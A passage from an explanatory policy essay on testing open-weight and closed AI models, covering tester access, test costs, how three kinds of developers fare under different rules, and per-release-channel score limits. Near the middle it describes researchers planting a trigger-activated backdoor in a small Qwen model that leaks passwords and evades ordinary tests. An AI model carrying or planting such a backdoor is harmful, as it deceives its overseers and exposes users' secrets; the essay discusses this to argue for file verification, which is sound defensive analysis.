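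Outside researchers have a particular reason to want open weights, because their access to closed models is limited. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a closed model before its release. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says that testers depend on the companies' goodwill and so "have to stay on their good side". Researchers can test a downloaded model without that goodwill, but if they find a serious problem, it is too late to keep the weights private.

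Amodei agrees with the letter about access and customer control, and about competition in at least some uses, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's best evidence comes from software security, where defenders can often fix a flaw in hours. Neither side has shown that its example holds for AI in general, and the effect of wide access probably differs between hacking and biology.

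The letter leaves open whether its signatories would accept compulsory tests. It acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", opposes banning them, and calls for rigorous evaluation and an end to "premature restrictions". It also says protections should be tied to demonstrated harms, whereas release tests are meant to find harms before they happen. This vagueness about testing probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, which are good evidence of opposition to a ban but weak evidence of opposition to testing.

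Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, so commercial interest alone does not explain why Anthropic stayed out. The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, and many of the smaller signatories build on open weights or host them.

### What testing costs

Opponents of new duties worry most about small developers. Whether the worry is justified depends on the test, because prices range from a few dollars to several million. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated the cost of automated tests at April 2025 prices. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected cost figures for longer tests of AI agents, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) roughly estimated the cost of outside audits.

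| Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A set of hacking tasks, on the open-weight Llama 3.2 90B | $2 |
| The same tasks, on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.5 | $197 |
| A test of general office and web tasks, on one agent | $8–2,829 |
| A test of whether an agent can reproduce 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Nine agent benchmarks on nine models, run once | $40,000 |
| The same nine benchmarks, run eight times for reliability | $320,000 |
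| A basic outside audit of a frontier developer | $300,000–600,000 |
| An audit with continuous access | Several million dollars a year |

Most of the benchmarks in the table measure ability, not safety, but a safety test that used agents in the same way would cost about as much to run. Open-weight models can be much cheaper to test, since running the model accounts for much of the cost. Llama 3.2 90B was weaker than GPT-4.5, so openness alone does not explain the difference in cost between them.

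AISI warned in July 2026 that tests with a small computing budget may understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Good tests are also expensive to write. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would need unpublished security flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

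A small developer can therefore afford to check whether its changes have weakened a model's refusals, but not to find out the worst an expert could do with the model. A leading developer can afford both. Hugging Face's article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so a basic audit would add about 1% or less to that cost.

### Three developers under each approach

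The approaches differ most in what would happen after a bad result. Their supporters have not settled all the details, so parts of this table are inferences from the proposals.

| | One bar | Separate rules with public rewards | No added burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for testing | The developer | The developer at first, and the government if the model qualifies | Whoever wants the result |
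| Who sees the results | The evaluator and the regulator, with a summary for the public | The government as buyer | Whoever the developer chooses, plus anyone who tests the published weights |
| What happens after a failed test | The developer releases the model more narrowly, or not at all | The developer gets no reward, and may also face a release rule | The developer decides |

#### A university lab

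Suppose a university lab trains a small language model on medical questions in Swahili and publishes everything. Under the single standard, the model would be far below any danger threshold. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt such models. The lab might spend a few dollars on automated tests and report the results in its paper. It could not earn public rewards for frontier models, but free testing tools would help.

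A lab that trains a small model on virus genomes is a harder case. A threshold based on size or general ability would miss this model, even if it could help redesign a dangerous virus. The danger may still be hypothetical. *Beyond the Binary* describes a 2025 report from the US National Academies, which found that specialised biology tools could not yet produce a pandemic virus by themselves. But the law should exempt models that lack dangerous abilities rather than exempt academia as a whole.

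The lab could not afford experts in biological weapons, so a public institute would have to pay for the test. The institute should also keep the detailed results from the public, because knowing exactly what the model does well could help an attacker. If the model failed, tiered release would let the lab share it with approved researchers. If the lab faced no added burden, it could publish the weights anyway, and its university's biosafety rules might be the only check.

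#### A start-up adapting a large model

Suppose a ten-person start-up further trains GLM-5.3 to handle insurance claims and sells access to the result. Its model may have kept nearly all of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. A single standard based only on capability would require a frontier audit that the company could not afford. Exempting start-ups would avoid this, but any developer could then avoid the audit by founding a start-up. Amodei welcomes proposals that exempt less capable models and gives models from start-ups as an example, but that example does not fit a start-up that adapts somebody else's frontier model.

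Dividing the work would make more sense. Z.ai, which has the expertise and the original training records, would pay for the worst-case test before publishing GLM-5.3. The start-up would pay to repeat the refusal tests and check how its agent handled real claims. It would show the results to the insurers that buy the service, and to a regulator on request.

Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the July letter, already advise companies to do part of this. In joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), they warn that a company running an open-weight model may have to supply the controls that a closed provider would handle. They also advise companies to use a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file they downloaded is the one the developer published. Behavioural tests cannot replace this check. In one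 experiment, researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a back door in a small Qwen model. The model revealed a project's passwords only when given a particular trigger, so an ordinary test would almost certainly have missed the back door.

If the adapted model failed its refusal test, the start-up could add a filter and test it again, because customers would only have hosted access. If it had also planned to publish the weights, a filter would not be enough, and it would have to retrain the model or sell only the hosted version. With no added burden, it could skip the tests unless an insurer asked for them, and in a regulated industry an insurer quite likely would.

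#### A leading developer

A developer like OpenAI or Moonshot can pay for every test in the table, so the main problem is who controls the evaluator. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. A common fund could pay evaluators instead, with each developer contributing according to its revenue and a public institute assigning the evaluators. The regulator would see the full results, and the public would see the scores, the methods and any reasons for releasing a model despite a poor result.

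After a failed test, a closed developer can strengthen its filters, limit access to trusted customers and test again. An open developer has fewer options once it has published the weights. Before release, it can remove the dangerous ability, as Moonshot and Tencent tried to do for hacking, or offer the model only as a hosted service. A single standard would require one of these steps. Under Hedlin's rewards, the developer would lose only the reward unless a release rule also applied, so it might release the model anyway if it expected to earn more by doing so.

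The case against added duties is therefore strong for the Swahili model and reasonable for much of what the start-up does. It is weak for a leading developer, which can afford the tests and whose mistakes affect the most people.

### A common minimum

Developers could share test methods and a reporting format, with a different limit for each way of releasing a model. Suppose a test measures how much a model helps with hacking, on a scale from 0 to 100. A new model scores 30 when attackers face the host's safeguards and 65 after experts have modified the weights. The limits below are invented.

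| Release channel | Score that counts | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 30, with safeguards under attack | 50 | Pass |
| Download by approved researchers | 65, after modification | 75 | Pass |
| Download by anyone | 65, after modification | 40 | Fail |

The developer could sell access at once and share the weights with approved researchers, but it would have to reduce the modified model's score to 40 before publishing the weights. The limit is strictest for public downloads, as Tse and colleagues propose. A closed developer that let customers retrain its model would also have to report the score after modification. The law would not need to define an "open" company, and Kimi K3 could move from hosted access to public download by passing the next test.

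This would also let governments set different limits using the same test. If China set the limit for public downloads at 70 and the EU set it at 40, a model that scored 65 could be released for download in China but not in the EU. The developer would pay for one test instead of two, and outsiders could see that the governments disagreed about acceptable risk, not about what the model could do.

Every Eval Ever, a project described in a Hugging Face article, already provides part of the reporting format. It converts results from several popular testing programs into one format so that others can reuse them. A developer, a university and an auditor may each pay for the same test because earlier results were published only as a single number in a report. According to the article, using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the known methods of shortening tests. Some details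 of safety results would need to stay secret, since a full record of a successful attack could serve as instructions.

A minimum reporting standard also has to require a statement of how much effort went into testing. Otherwise, a developer could spend $50 on a test that needs $50,000 and report a reassuringly low score in the correct format. For open-weight models, the standard would have to include tests run after the model has been modified, in line with the criteria Paskov and colleagues proposed for RAND. Evaluators would share the method but keep some test questions private.

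Open developers may still see a stricter limit for public downloads as a partial ban, and for the most dangerous models it would be one. But if evaluators apply the limits separately to hacking, biology and other risks, a developer can reduce one ability and publish the model with the rest intact. Kimi K3.1 Pro's continued lead in general ability suggests that a model may lose little general ability when its developer reduces a specific one, at least for hacking.

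Governments and companies could probably agree on a common minimum sooner than on a single pass mark, because a published score, like a CVE number, does not oblige anyone to act. A regulator, a hub or a group of large buyers would still have to set the limit and refuse models that exceeded it.
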